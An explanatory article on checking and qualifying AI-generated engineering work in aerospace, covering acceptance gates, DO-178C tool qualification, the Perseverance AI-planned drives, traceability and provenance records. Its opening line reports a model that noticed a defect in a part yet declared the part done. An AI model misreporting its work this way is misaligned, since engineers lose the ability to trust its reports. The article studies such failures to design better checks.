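One of the five remaining failures was a bushing, a sleeve that lines a hole, whose bore stopped halfway through. The model noted the short bore in its final message but declared the part done anyway, whereas an independent gate would have rejected it.

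These percentages won't transfer directly to a rocket program. The ambiguous bracket accounts for many of the failures, and without it the rates fall to 11.1% and 1.4%. None of the four models was among the strongest available by late 2026. But the remedy takes little effort and doesn't depend on which model a team uses.

### How many samples a statistical gate needs

A statistical gate suits work that a program repeats many times. In a hypothetical example from Tan, an AI drafts summaries of standard inspection records for many parts. Each summary gets a score based on signals such as automated tests. Engineers check a sample of summaries by hand, and the team uses their findings to set a threshold score. The gate then accepts summaries that score above the threshold and sends the rest to a person.

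In the simplest case, the team fixes the gate in advance, and engineers then check *k* independent accepted summaries and find no errors. If the true error rate were *η*, the chance of this happening would be (1 − *η*)<sup>*k*</sup>. To say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below *η*, the team needs that chance to be 5% or less:

$$(1-\eta)^k \leq 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\eta)}$$

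For an error rate of 1%, 0.99<sup>299</sup> is 0.0495, just under the limit, so the team needs 299 samples.

| Error rate to rule out | Accepted samples needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Only accepted samples count, so the team needs more than 299 drafts. If the gate accepts 60% of drafts, the team needs about 500 to get 299 accepted samples. A plan that allows for one error needs 473 accepted samples instead of 299. This simple formula no longer applies if the team used the same samples to choose the threshold.

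The team must also show that the gate accepts a reasonable share of drafts, since a gate that rejects everything never accepts an error. Even then, the result applies to the accepted summaries as a group and doesn't show that any particular one is correct.

This method does not work for one-off designs because there is nothing to sample. The invented rocket stage has one pressurization system, so no collection of 299 similar hazard tables exists. Asking the model for the same table 299 times would only measure how it behaves on one input. If that input leaves out the vent line, all 299 tables might leave out the ice hazard.

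Model updates are a problem even for repetitive work, because the result applies to a single model version. A team that accepts ten drafts a week would need 30 weeks to collect 299, and by then the provider may have released a new model. The team could keep using the old version as long as the provider offers it, but would miss the improvements.

Models that check one another can miss the same errors. Tan cites research on more than 350 language models that found their errors were substantially correlated. A team can include agreement between models in the gate's score, but it still needs human-checked samples to learn how well that agreement predicts a correct output.

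### Comparison with the existing process

A gate with a known error rate may still be worse than the process it replaces. For recurring work, Tan derives a lower bound on the improvement:

$$d_{\text{gate}} - d_M \geq P(E)\,\big[\,q_M - \eta - \gamma\,\big]$$

The left side is the change in the probability that the deliverable meets the real requirement. *P*(*E*) is the share of AI drafts that the gate accepts, and *q*<sub>M</sub> is how often the existing process would have gone wrong on those jobs. Among accepted drafts, *η* is the share that violate the checkable requirement, and *γ* is the share that satisfy it but fail the real one.

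Suppose a gate accepts 80% of drafts, engineers would have made mistakes on 5% of those jobs, *η* is 1% and *γ* is 2%. The new process is better than the old one by at least 0.8 × (5 − 1 − 2) = 1.6 percentage points. If *γ* is 6%, the new process is worse, even though the gate is equally accurate.

The formula assumes that the fallback handles rejected jobs as well as the existing process would have. It also requires the engineers' error rate on the accepted jobs, which may be far lower than their overall rate if the gate mostly accepts easy ones. Few programs can calculate the result, because *γ* is often impossible to measure. The formula is more useful as a warning that even a perfect checker, with *η* at zero, can leave a program worse off if it checks the wrong thing.

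### The wing-spar study

Tan then applied the framework to a structural analysis of a 2.4-meter section of aluminum wing spar. The analysis had 17 units of work. One used a deterministic gate, six kept conventional tools, four used human adjudication and six used human judgment with AI advice. A statistical gate was not an option because the design was a one-off. Tool versions, acceptance rules and fallbacks were fixed before the run.

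The deterministic gate was for a CAD program that would generate the spar's geometry. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the program in about 40 seconds, without access to the checker or the reference design. The gate then worked as follows:

1. It ran the program with a time limit of 120 seconds.
2. It confirmed that the program had produced a single file in the right format and units.
3. It reloaded the file separately and measured features such as the holes, stiffeners and surface areas.
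4. It accepted the design only if every measurement was within tolerance, which for positions was a thousandth of a millimeter.

The design passed all 23 checks on the first attempt. If it had failed, the AI would have had two more attempts, guided by a list of the failed checks. If those had failed too, a program written by an engineer would have had to pass the same gate, and if that had also failed, work would have stopped. Tan had tested the gate beforehand on 15 designs with deliberate geometric errors, such as a hole 1 mm out of place, and it had rejected all of them.

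That is good evidence for the gate, but one success is not enough to judge how reliably the AI writes such programs. The geometry was also simple, with only six flat faces.

Finite-element software divides a structure into a mesh of small pieces and calculates the stress in each. Engineers repeat the calculation with a finer mesh to see whether the results converge, meaning they stop changing much. The study's rule for the stress analysis allowed stresses to change by no more than 5% between the medium and fine meshes.

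On the flange, the spar's broad outer strip, the peak stress under the heaviest load rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals (MPa):

$$c = \frac{|246.5-182.6|}{246.5} = 25.9\%$$

The higher figure was only 53% of the 469 MPa at which the material would begin to deform permanently. But the rule required a converged result, and the stress might have kept rising with an even finer mesh. Stress in the stiffeners also changed too much, by 16.4%. The software therefore withheld a pass on all four stress criteria and referred them to engineering judgment. The buckling results converged and passed comfortably.

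Another gap between a requirement and its check contributed to the problem. The rule excluded the area where the model clamps the spar at its root, because an unreliable stress peak was expected there. It made no allowance for a second, unexpected peak at the tip, where the load enters. AI had helped draft the acceptance criteria, and Tan had approved them before seeing any results.

A later check of the middle of the flange, away from both ends, showed a change of only 0.2%. Rewriting the rule at that point to exclude the tip as well would have made the flange result look settled. Tan kept the rule, recorded the problem as a limitation, and left any better rule for a future run.

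The author ran the study and made all the human judgments, so ten of the 17 units depended on one person with an interest in the framework. The spar model was idealized, and nobody independently repeated the stress calculations. The study did not compare the framework with a conventional process, so the paper claims no gain in productivity. It also does not claim certification or that the spar is safe. It does show that an engineer can carry out the framework on a real analysis, and that rules fixed in advance can keep a favorable number from passing automatically.

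### DUCTILE

The wing-spar study kept AI out of the chain of calculations. In *DUCTILE*, Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson (2026) gave AI a larger role by having an LLM coordinate the conventional tools that do the calculations. They tested the system at GKN Aerospace, which makes jet engine components and employs the lead author.

DUCTILE reads the company's written procedure and the incoming data, proposes a plan for an engineer to approve, writes a script to prepare the data, and runs the established tools. In the test, it had to process new loads for a structure at the rear of a jet engine's turbine. The file used a different format, imperial units, and new names for points on the structure. The engine maker also wanted a 4% increase in the forces along one axis. A conventional script would have failed on the format or the names. If someone had overlooked the units or the correction,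 the script would have given wrong numbers without warning.

DUCTILE, running on Claude Opus 4.6, handled all four changes correctly in all ten runs. Two engineers also used it and got identical results, though one delegated the whole task and the other went step by step. The reference answer for the ten runs was the first engineer's output, which DUCTILE had helped produce, although a company expert had checked it independently.

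Pradas-Gómez and colleagues calculate that it takes 299 straight passes to show a 99% success rate with 95% confidence, the same figure as for the statistical gate. They recommend only ten or more runs before deployment, and more for critical work, because running tests costs money and an engineer still reviews the output. At the same confidence level, ten straight passes show only that the success rate on the tested case is at least 74%. This could be enough if an engineer thoroughly checks the AI's work, but it is weak evidence for reducing those checks. The researchers also recommend repeating the tests whenever the model, prompt, tools or documentation changes.

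Leaving the calculations to verified tools removes one source of error. But AI still produces the script that prepares the data, and a verified tool will process loads in the wrong units without a warning. Under Tan's framework, the script would need its own acceptance rule. An engineer could adjudicate it, or a program could add a deterministic gate that compares the total forces before and after conversion, allowing for the 4% correction.

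That gate would work only if someone had written the correction down. In the test, the task description included it. But while developing the system, the researchers found that the company's procedures left out steps experienced engineers knew from practice, and had to add them.

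## Qualifying an AI tool or verifying its output

Aviation had rules for relying on software tools long before LLMs. A team that uses a tool to develop aircraft software can either verify all of the tool's output, in which case how the tool works hardly matters, or qualify the tool and skip some of that verification. *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, a briefing from LDRA, which sells testing tools, quotes the purpose of qualification, which is to ensure that a tool gives at least as much confidence as the work it eliminates, reduces or automates.

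### Software levels and tool qualification levels

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C. RTCA, a US standards organization, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, completed it in 2011 along with DO-330, a companion document on tools. The FAA circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts the two documents as a way to show that software meets the regulations. A company may propose another method, but if it chooses the circular's method, it must follow that method in all applicable respects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has closely matching guidance. The FAA circular covers aircraft, engines and propellers, so the hypothetical rocket-stage company could ignore it, but would still have to choose between qualifying its tools and verifying their output.

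Under DO-178C, each piece of software has a level that depends on how bad the consequences of a failure could be. Umer (2025), in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*, gives the number of objectives at each level and how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code:

| Level | Possible result of a failure | Objectives | Code coverage |
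|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths and loss of the aircraft | 71 | Each condition in a decision changes the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Each decision comes out both true and false |
| C | Major: a much higher workload for the crew, or physical distress | 62 | Each statement runs at least once |
| D | Minor: slightly less capability or comfort | 26 | None |

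There is also a level E for software that cannot affect safety, and the verification objectives don't apply to it.

A tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates work that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output. That is the rule as explained in the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informational paper from a joint RTCA and EUROCAE user group. How strict the qualification must be depends on the software level and on three criteria:

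- Criterion 1: the tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error. A code generator is the standard example.
- Criterion 2: the tool could fail to detect an error, and the team uses its result to justify dropping other checks as well.
- Criterion 3: the tool could fail to detect an error, but the team drops only the check that the tool performs.

The same tool can fall under criterion 2 on one project and criterion 3 on another. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that the two criteria differ only in how much credit the team claims for the tool. Suppose a tool searches code for calculations that could produce a number too large to store. If the team stops searching by hand, criterion 3 applies. If it also drops some tests with extreme inputs because the tool found nothing, criterion 2 applies.

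The criterion and the software level together determine one of five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest. The FAA's circular and Rapita Systems, another vendor of verification tools, give the same scheme:

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

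According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a TQL-1 tool has to meet 76 objectives, more than the 71 for level A software. Most tools are at TQL-5 and have to meet only 14. At that level, the team treats the tool as a black box and needs no evidence of how it was developed.

### An AI code generator for level A software

Suppose a company is developing an airliner's flight control computer, which is typically level A, and has an LLM write one function. The requirement is to limit the rudder to 5 degrees when the airspeed is above 250 knots and the flaps are up. If the company verifies the output in full, the work goes roughly like this:

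1. An engineer compares the code with the requirement and the software design, and checks that it follows the company's coding standard.
2. Test engineers write tests from the requirement, without using the code as a guide, and run them on the finished program.
3. They measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. At level A they must show that airspeed and flap position can each change the outcome alone. This takes three tests: fast with flaps up, slow with flaps up, and fast with flaps down.
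4. They account for any code that no test reached.

The last two steps can catch things that a reader would let through. For example, the LLM might add a branch that keeps the last rudder limit if the airspeed signal disappears. The engineer might approve it because it looks sensible. But no requirement mentions it, so the tests probably won't reach it, and the coverage measurement will show the gap. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, notes that code without a requirement is a certification finding even if it works. The company would have to either remove the branch or write a requirement for it and work out whether keeping the last limit is safe.

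After all this, the LLM needs no qualification, because the company has not relied on it for anything. But nobody has checked whether 250 knots was the right speed. Pothon points out that validating software requirements is outside the scope of DO-178C and belongs to the system-level process. If an LLM also drafted the requirement and wrote 250 when the rudder needed protection starting at 200, the code could still pass all four steps.

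If the company is behind schedule and skips the first step, the review, because the tests are passing, the LLM becomes a criterion 1 tool for level A software. It must then be qualified at TQL-1, which adds 76 objectives. The Forum for Aeronautical Software gives almost the same case as its example of a TQL-1 tool, a program that turns diagrams into level A source code that nobody then reviews against the diagrams.

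The forum says compilers, which translate source code into instructions a computer can run, don't need qualification because system and software testing verifies their output. Testing doesn't exempt the LLM in the same way, because DO-178C also has objectives for the source code itself, such as following the coding standard, and code can pass every test without meeting them.

Even a successful qualification would remove only part of the company's verification work. Pothon describes the benefit of qualifying a conventional code generator, which translates a design model into source code. The team can skip most of the source code review, because qualification gives confidence that "what is in the model is in the code". It still has to check the code's longest running time and confirm that the generator processed every input file. The generator also can't show that the model itself was right.

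A cheaper approach is to leave the LLM unqualified and qualify a conventional program that checks its code. A checker can't insert errors into the aircraft's software, so it needs only TQL-4 or TQL-5. Pothon lists what a team must consider with this approach. The checker must cover every objective the team wants to stop checking by hand, and the team must configure it correctly. No single error should be able to affect both the LLM and the checker, which is a reason not to have the same LLM write the checker. The LLM must also be unable to interfere with the checker, so an AI agent must not have permission to edit the checker's settings.

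Using a program to check AI-written code is probably the most practical way to save review time. A program can easily check whether the code follows a naming rule, but checking whether it does everything the requirements call for is much harder, and a team may still need engineers for that.

### Why an LLM is hard to qualify

Qualification starts with the company writing down what it needs the tool to do, which the developer turns into detailed tool requirements. From TQL-4 upward, these have to describe everything the tool can do. For a conventional code generator, they include every rule for translating the input into code, so engineers can check the rules and then test whether the generator follows them. No such list exists for an LLM, because its behavior comes from training, and an engineer can't work out from any document what code it will write for a given prompt.

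Requirements can be a problem for ordinary tools too. *Is my STPA tool safe?* (2025), a presentation on qualifying hazard analysis software, notes that DO-330 relies on proper requirements but gives no guidance on which methods to use to find them. The presentation proposes running STPA on the tool itself, much as Tetteh and Fleming later did with their LLM tool. This can produce good requirements for the software around a model, such as not sending a report with unresolved errors, but it doesn't produce a specification of the model.

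The next difficulty is testing. A conventional generator applies the same translation rules to a whole class of inputs, so a few well-chosen files can represent the class. Zietsman notes that even an unchanged LLM may give different outputs for identical inputs, since it usually generates text partly at random. A company that ran its own copy could turn off most of this randomness, but a reworded comment or a renamed variable might still lead to different code. Testers would therefore have no sound basis for choosing representative prompts.

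Qualifying a tool also requires evidence of how it was developed. For commercial tools, DO-330 divides the objectives between the tool's user and its developer. In the typical division Pothon summarizes, the developer is responsible for all the tool development objectives and for its own verification of each stage. The supplier of an LLM would therefore have to show how it specified, built and tested the model. According to another paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, at TQL-1 to TQL-4, software used to develop or verify a tool also needs qualification if nobody verifies that software's output. For an LLM, this could include the programs that prepared the training data and ran the training. Suppliers of general-purpose models have little reason to do all this for one industry.

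Much of this difficulty disappears at TQL-5. Suppose the company has engineers write the code and uses an LLM only to look for violations of the coding standard. The LLM's opaque training doesn't matter then, because TQL-5 requires no evidence about how the tool was developed. The company still has to define what the tool must detect, show that it does so in the environment where engineers will use it, and analyze its known problems. But the requirements that are easiest to test are often the ones that least need an LLM. A conventional program can find every use of a forbidden command. An LLM might be better at finding confusing code, but a tester would have no clear way to decide whether it had met the requirement to "find confusing code".

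### What a model update would require

A company that did manage to qualify an LLM would have to keep it qualified. Pothon explains how DO-330 treats three situations, and each has a rough equivalent for an LLM:

| What has changed | What DO-330 calls for | Equivalent for an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the version, requirements and environment are the same, and the TQL is the same or lower | The team confirms this and reuses the tool | A downloaded model with the same weights, settings and prompt |
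| Only the environment | An analysis of whether the earlier tests still represent the new environment, and of the user's own checks | The same downloaded model on new computers |
| The tool itself | An impact analysis to identify what needs verifying again | A new model from the supplier |

When an ordinary tool changes, an impact analysis can save a lot of retesting. If the supplier of a code generator changes only how it handles division, the team can concentrate on tests that involve division. A new LLM may differ from the old one in any of its behavior, and the supplier's release notes won't list which prompts now produce different code, so the team would probably have to test everything again. A team that uses a model on the supplier's servers has even less control, because the supplier may retire the qualified version.

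DO-330 dates from 2011 and has no category for prompts. Zietsman, who is promoting his own framework for documents that govern AI, reads the standard's rules as depending on whether a change affects the relationship between the tool's output and the certification objectives. That test is useful for prompts. A new prompt can change the code as much as a new model can, so a team should treat it as a change to the tool. The DUCTILE paper similarly recommends new tests after any change to the prompt.

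Frequent updates also make it harder to build a track record. According to Pothon, a team might first qualify a checking tool at TQL-5 and keep its other checks. If those other checks never find anything over a long period, the team can use that history to support a higher level of qualification and then drop the extra checks. An LLM that changes every few months would have to restart that history with each change.

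None of this applies to a company that verifies the output in full. It can change models the day a better one comes out, because it never relied on the old one being correct. Given how quickly models are improving, this may be the best practical argument for verification.

### EASA's position

In a September 2026 paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said that an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If an organization relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

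EASA's paper applies the same principle as DO-178C, but beyond software. It covers AI-based tools used by approved organizations, so it could extend to an AI-drafted hazard analysis. The paper is a discussion document rather than a rule, and it would leave each area of aviation to use its own criteria to decide which tools need qualification.

EASA's exemption requires the output to be fully verified. Engineers can fully verify the dimensions of a bracket, or check a function against its requirement, but they have no known correct hazard table to check the AI's version against. The table therefore can't qualify for the exemption, and the LLM that wrote it is a poor candidate for tool qualification. The remaining option is for safety engineers to do the complete analysis themselves, take no credit for the AI's version, and use it only to look for additions to their own. Similarly, under the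 Forum for Aeronautical Software's rules for airborne software, a tool needs no qualification if the team doesn't use it to show compliance. This approach saves little or no time, but it might produce a better table.

The word "independently" can also be abused. According to Zietsman, DO-178C evidence has to survive review by someone other than the person who produced it. If an LLM wrote the code, the engineer who prompted it could argue that she didn't produce it and can therefore review it. That would defeat the purpose, because she chose the input and is likely to overlook whatever she left out of it. The company should have another engineer do the review. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

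*Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) classifies engineering uses of LLMs by the model's autonomy, its impact and how observable the artifact is. Observability seems especially relevant to the choice between verifying the output and qualifying the tool, because a team needs to know less about a tool when errors in its output are easier to see.

### The draft ISO/IEC annex and an objection to it

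ISO and IEC are developing ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, a technical specification on AI and functional safety for use with safety standards in many industries. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from Germany's standards body, lists the specification's scope as including the use of AI to design, develop and verify safety-related functions. An annex covers classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems. The specification was still a draft in June 2026. Comments on a companion volume of examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, had closed that April.

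Siddique, who modeled how an AI draft can narrow an engineer's thinking, believes the annex addresses the wrong problem. As he describes it, the annex treats AI output as correct or incorrect and deals with whether people can catch the errors. A plausible but incomplete hazard list wouldn't count as a malfunction, yet it could make a reviewer less likely to find what is missing. He adds that two analyses can look identical on paper even when engineers reasoned through one and only edited the other.

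Existing qualification rules pay some attention to users. DO-330 includes tests of the tool in the environment where people will use it, and the Forum for Aeronautical Software says users must understand how to use a qualified tool correctly. But Siddique is right that there is a gap, because a team could satisfy all of this without measuring whether the tool makes its engineers worse at finding hazards.

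Verifying the output instead of qualifying the tool doesn't avoid the problem, since Siddique is mainly concerned about the engineer who reviews an AI's draft. The risk is probably smaller for code, because the engineer can compare it with a written requirement. For a hazard analysis, the engineer has only the system description and their own knowledge.

Siddique proposes qualifying the whole way of working. An assessor would check whether the AI or the engineer went first, whether the AI is good enough for that arrangement, and who originally identified each failure. The CfAA, a research center at the University of York, argues that organizations need to build a wider system around a generative AI tool to compensate for its errors, which may be more like developing custom software than using a vendor's program. Either approach would reduce the savings that attract managers to AI, but both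 address the people and procedures that tool qualification mostly leaves out.

More aviation guidance is coming. ELISA's slides list the standard ED-324/ARP6983, planned for the end of 2026, and a third issue of EASA's AI concept paper, which EASA published as a proposal in June. A company that generates aircraft code with an LLM can already apply DO-178C's rule for tools whose output the company verifies. That rule covers any kind of tool.

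### The AI-planned drives on Mars

The team behind NASA's Perseverance rover verified an AI's output rather than qualifying the AI. The rover drove 210 meters on December 8, 2025, and 246 meters on December 10, along routes planned by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the rover, describes the drives in *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Signals take too long to reach Mars for anyone to steer the rover from Earth, so planners normally study the terrain and send it a series of waypoints. A bad route could end the mission. In 2009, an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out.

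Claude used orbital images and terrain slope data to identify features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *The first AI-planned drive on another planet* adds that Claude built the path from ten-meter segments, critiqued and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. JPL's engineers had first given Claude data and knowledge from years of driving the rover.

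The engineers then reviewed the plan and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. Part of the route ran through a narrow corridor between sand ripples. Images taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly, so the engineers divided that part of the route more precisely. JPL didn't mention any changes in its announcement. It described the route as created without the input of human planners and said the AI used the same imagery and data that planners rely on. If Anthropic's account is right, those two statements are not quite accurate.

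Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in making the drives look impressive. It is also the source for the engineers' estimate that using Claude will halve planning time. Its admission that people had to correct the route is more believable because it makes Claude look slightly worse.

Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL says this was to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic describes a broader check that also projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards along the route. Even if the check was that broad, it could test the route only against the terrain data in the simulation. If that data doesn't show a patch of soft sand, the virtual rover will drive across it without trouble, however many variables the engineers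 check.

The ground-level pictures were a different kind of check because they contained information Claude had lacked. The rover's own navigation system also gave some protection. It can steer around obstacles between waypoints, but it detects only what is near the rover and can't plan far ahead.

Neither account gives the criteria for the route or names who approved it, so the public record doesn't show that the decision was fully governed. It does describe a sensible division of work: Claude drafted the route, a simulator checked the commands, and people with better images checked the terrain.

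Two successful drives would be a poor reason for managers to shorten that last review, which they may want to do if planning with Claude becomes routine. By the formula for a statistical gate, two successes rule out only failure rates above about 78% at 95% confidence, and the plans for those drives included the engineers' corrections.

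## Traceability from AI output to requirement and decision

Traceability consists of recorded links between each item, its sources and whatever people built on it. An engineer can check AI-written code against its requirement without knowing where the requirement came from. But if someone later changes the airspeed in that requirement from 250 knots to 200, the company needs those links to find all the code and tests that depend on it.

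### Links in both directions

*SWE-052*, a page in NASA's software engineering handbook, covers the agency's rule on two-way traceability, meaning links that people can follow in either direction. For the classes of software with the fullest requirements, project managers must link higher-level requirements to software requirements, software requirements to the design, and the design to the code. They must also link software requirements to the tests that verify them, to system hazards, and to recorded cases where the software fell short.

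Suppose the invented rocket stage has software that can shut off the gas feeding its liquid-oxygen tank. One chain of links might be:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Need | The tank must not burst and kill someone |
| Requirement | The software closes the supply valve when tank pressure exceeds 4 bar |
| Design | A pressure monitor reads two sensors and commands the valve |
| Code | The function that compares the readings with the limit |
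| Test | Raise the simulated pressure to 4.1 bar and confirm that the valve closes |

Engineers follow these links forward from a requirement to find gaps, such as missing code or a missing test. They follow them backward to find functions nobody asked for, which NASA calls "orphans", such as the extra branch an LLM might add to the rudder code. They also use the links to judge the effect of a change. If they raise the limit to 5 bar, the links lead them to a test that still requires the valve to close at 4.1 bar.

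However, links can connect only what someone has written down. The AI-drafted hazard table has no row for ice in the vent line, so the program has no requirement or test for it. Even if every hazard in the table were fully linked, the links would not reveal this omission.

### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because nobody had properly checked a piece of software against a written requirement. The spacecraft used spinning wheels to control its orientation and occasionally fired small thrusters to slow the wheels down. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path. Conventional software on the ground calculated the size of each push, and navigators used the results to estimate the spacecraft's position.

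According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface specification required the software to give each push, or impulse, in newton-seconds. The software gave it in pound-force seconds:

$$1\ \text{lbf·s} = 4.45\ \text{N·s}$$

A push of 10 pound-force seconds is 44.5 newton-seconds, but the navigation software would have read it as 10 newton-seconds, so the navigators underestimated the effect of every firing by a factor of 4.45. Each error was small, but the firings happened 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected, and the errors added up over nine months.

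| Estimate of the spacecraft's closest approach to Mars | Altitude |
|---|---|
| Planned, with the last course correction | 226 km |
| Navigators' estimates during the following week | 150–170 km |
| Estimate about an hour before arrival | As low as 110 km |
| Recalculated after the loss, with the correct units | 57 km |

Engineers thought 80 km was the lowest altitude the spacecraft could survive. It either broke up in the atmosphere or flew back out into orbit around the Sun.

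The requirement was clear and correct, but it was not properly linked to its verification. The developers and testers had not used the specification properly, and there was no sign of an end-to-end test. The investigators told the team behind the sister mission, Mars Polar Lander, to build a matrix covering the verification of every requirement, including those for interfaces. In such a matrix, a missing check on the newton-seconds requirement would have been easy to see. *Lost In Translation* (2009), a later NASA case study, also advises tracing verification directly to mission requirements.

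A filled cell might not have saved the orbiter, though. Navigators couldn't use the files for the first four months of the flight because of errors in the file format and the spacecraft's orientation data. Engineers fixed those errors but left the units wrong. If the matrix had linked the specification to a test that checked only the format, the cell would have been filled, but the test would not have caught the unit error.

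The navigators had other chances to catch the error. Within about a week of starting to use the files, they could see that the numbers were too low, but they relied on e-mail instead of the formal system for reporting problems. The spacecraft was also calculating the same pushes in the correct units and sending the results to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. The investigators thought that comparing those results with the tracking data early on might have revealed the error.

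An AI agent might have noticed the units, as DUCTILE did when it processed engine loads. But even if an AI usually converts units correctly, the program still needs a recorded check that the numbers match the specification.

### What a provenance record must hold

Traceability links can identify the requirement behind a hazard control, but they don't establish how an AI produced the hazard table or who approved it. That takes a provenance record. For the invented table, it would need to hold:

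| Item | What to save | What it helps people find out later |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact version, not just the product's name | Which other documents came from a version with a known fault |
| Settings | The degree of randomness, length limits and any standing instructions | Whether a later run used the same conditions |
| Prompt | The full text, including earlier messages in the chat | What the engineer asked for |
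| Source documents | The system description and its revision number | Whether the model had any information about the vent line |
| Output | The forty rows as the model wrote them | Which errors came from the model |
| Edits | Each change and who made it | Which errors came from an editor |
| Checks | What the reviewer compared with what, and the result | Whether anyone looked for missing hazards |
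| Person accepting | Name and authority | Who made the decision |
| Reason | Why the table was good enough for this use, and the evidence consulted | Whether the decision still holds after a design change |

Most AI logging tools could capture the first five items automatically. The last two depend on people, and they turn a technical log into the record of a decision. Tan's framework requires both.

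When software acts on an AI's output without waiting for a person, *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) recommends that the record include the decision rule and the resulting action. For example, if the software closed any hazard that a model rated as unlikely, investigators would need to know what rating counted as unlikely.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the record should be in time order and tamper-evident, meaning that any later alteration would be noticeable. Otherwise, someone could add a missing reason after an accident and make it look as if it had been there all along. The record should also include waivers, which are decisions to let something proceed despite an unmet rule.

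A record is also more useful if people can search it. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) proposes using PROV, a web standard for recording which activities produced a document and which people or software were responsible. An auditor could then look up which model version drafted part of a safety argument, what evidence supports it, and who approved it. If a company discovered that one version often confused valves that fail open with valves that fail closed, it could list every document that version had helped write, instead of having someone read through a folder of saved chats.

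### Why the prompt alone is not enough

Saving only the prompt may not be enough to recreate an output later, even with the same model. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues explain that an LLM writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats with the longer text as its input. If the model gives "regulator" a 60% chance of starting the next row and "valve" a 40% chance, two runs could start that row differently, and everything that follows depends on that choice.

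*A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi, 2026) measured how much an AI assistant's output varied between runs. The assistant classified five drone operations in four ways, such as by the level of risk to people on the ground, and repeated each classification ten times with the randomness set low. On average, the category was consistent 92% of the time, but the explanations were only 58% similar. The similarity measure compares wording, so some of the explanations may have meant the same thing.

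Agreement between runs doesn't prove that an answer is right. When the assistant had to choose the likely regulatory route for an operation, its answers were 83% consistent, but the most common answer from the ten runs was right only about two-thirds of the time.

Rerunning a prompt is even less reliable after several years. The supplier may have withdrawn the model, and the documents the AI searched may have changed. The Aerospace Industries Association therefore recommends that companies treat training data, models and the software environments used to develop and run them like source code, and store them for the product's entire life. If the design changes or a part fails, engineers can then recreate, evaluate and update the AI-based function. The association also wants companies to control versions of the stored material, keep it secure and plan for recovering it after a disaster.

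This is sensible for a model that a company trained itself. A company that rents a commercial LLM normally has neither the model nor its training data, and an aircraft may stay in service for decades after the supplier has withdrawn the model. The company can still save everything in the provenance record, which is enough to establish what the engineers received and accepted. It could also use a downloadable model for work it expects to revisit, though the quality might be lower. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues say engineers should at least be able to find the cause of a difference between two runs, which is more achievable than exact repetition.

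### The LOGIC benchmark

AI can help engineers with tracing as well as produce documents that they need to trace. Shoaib, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIC*, tested this on changes to aircraft electrical designs. One revision of a design may contain several unrelated changes, and an engineer's request may cover only some of them. In their example, someone has asked to move a wire to a different connector pin for a cooling system, but the same revision also changes the thickness of another wire and updates some equipment.

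The system in the October 2026 study works as follows:

1. Conventional software compares the old and new designs and lists every difference.
2. An LLM reads the request and the list, then selects the changes that the request covers. It can also abstain if the request is too unclear or matches nothing.
3. The software rejects any selection that is not on the list.
4. Fixed rules find the parts affected by each selected change. They start from the changed part and follow links to wires, pins, requirements and tests, up to three links away.

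The benchmark has 168 scenarios. The request covers at least one change in 144 scenarios, and the right response in the other 24 is to abstain. The lists contain 4, 16 or 64 changes. Shoaib and colleagues compared three LLMs with two simple methods. The first is an exact-text rule that selects a change if the request contains a piece of text found only in that change's record. The second selects the changes that share the most words with the request.

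They scored the selections with F1, which penalizes both wrong selections and missed ones:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

*TP* is the number of correct selections, *FP* the number of wrong ones and *FN* the number missed. If a request covers two changes and a model selects one of them plus an unrelated change, the score is 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5.

| Method | Requests with identifying text (96 cases) | Requests paraphrased through relationships (12 cases) |
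|---|---|---|
| Exact-text rule | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Word overlap | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.64 |
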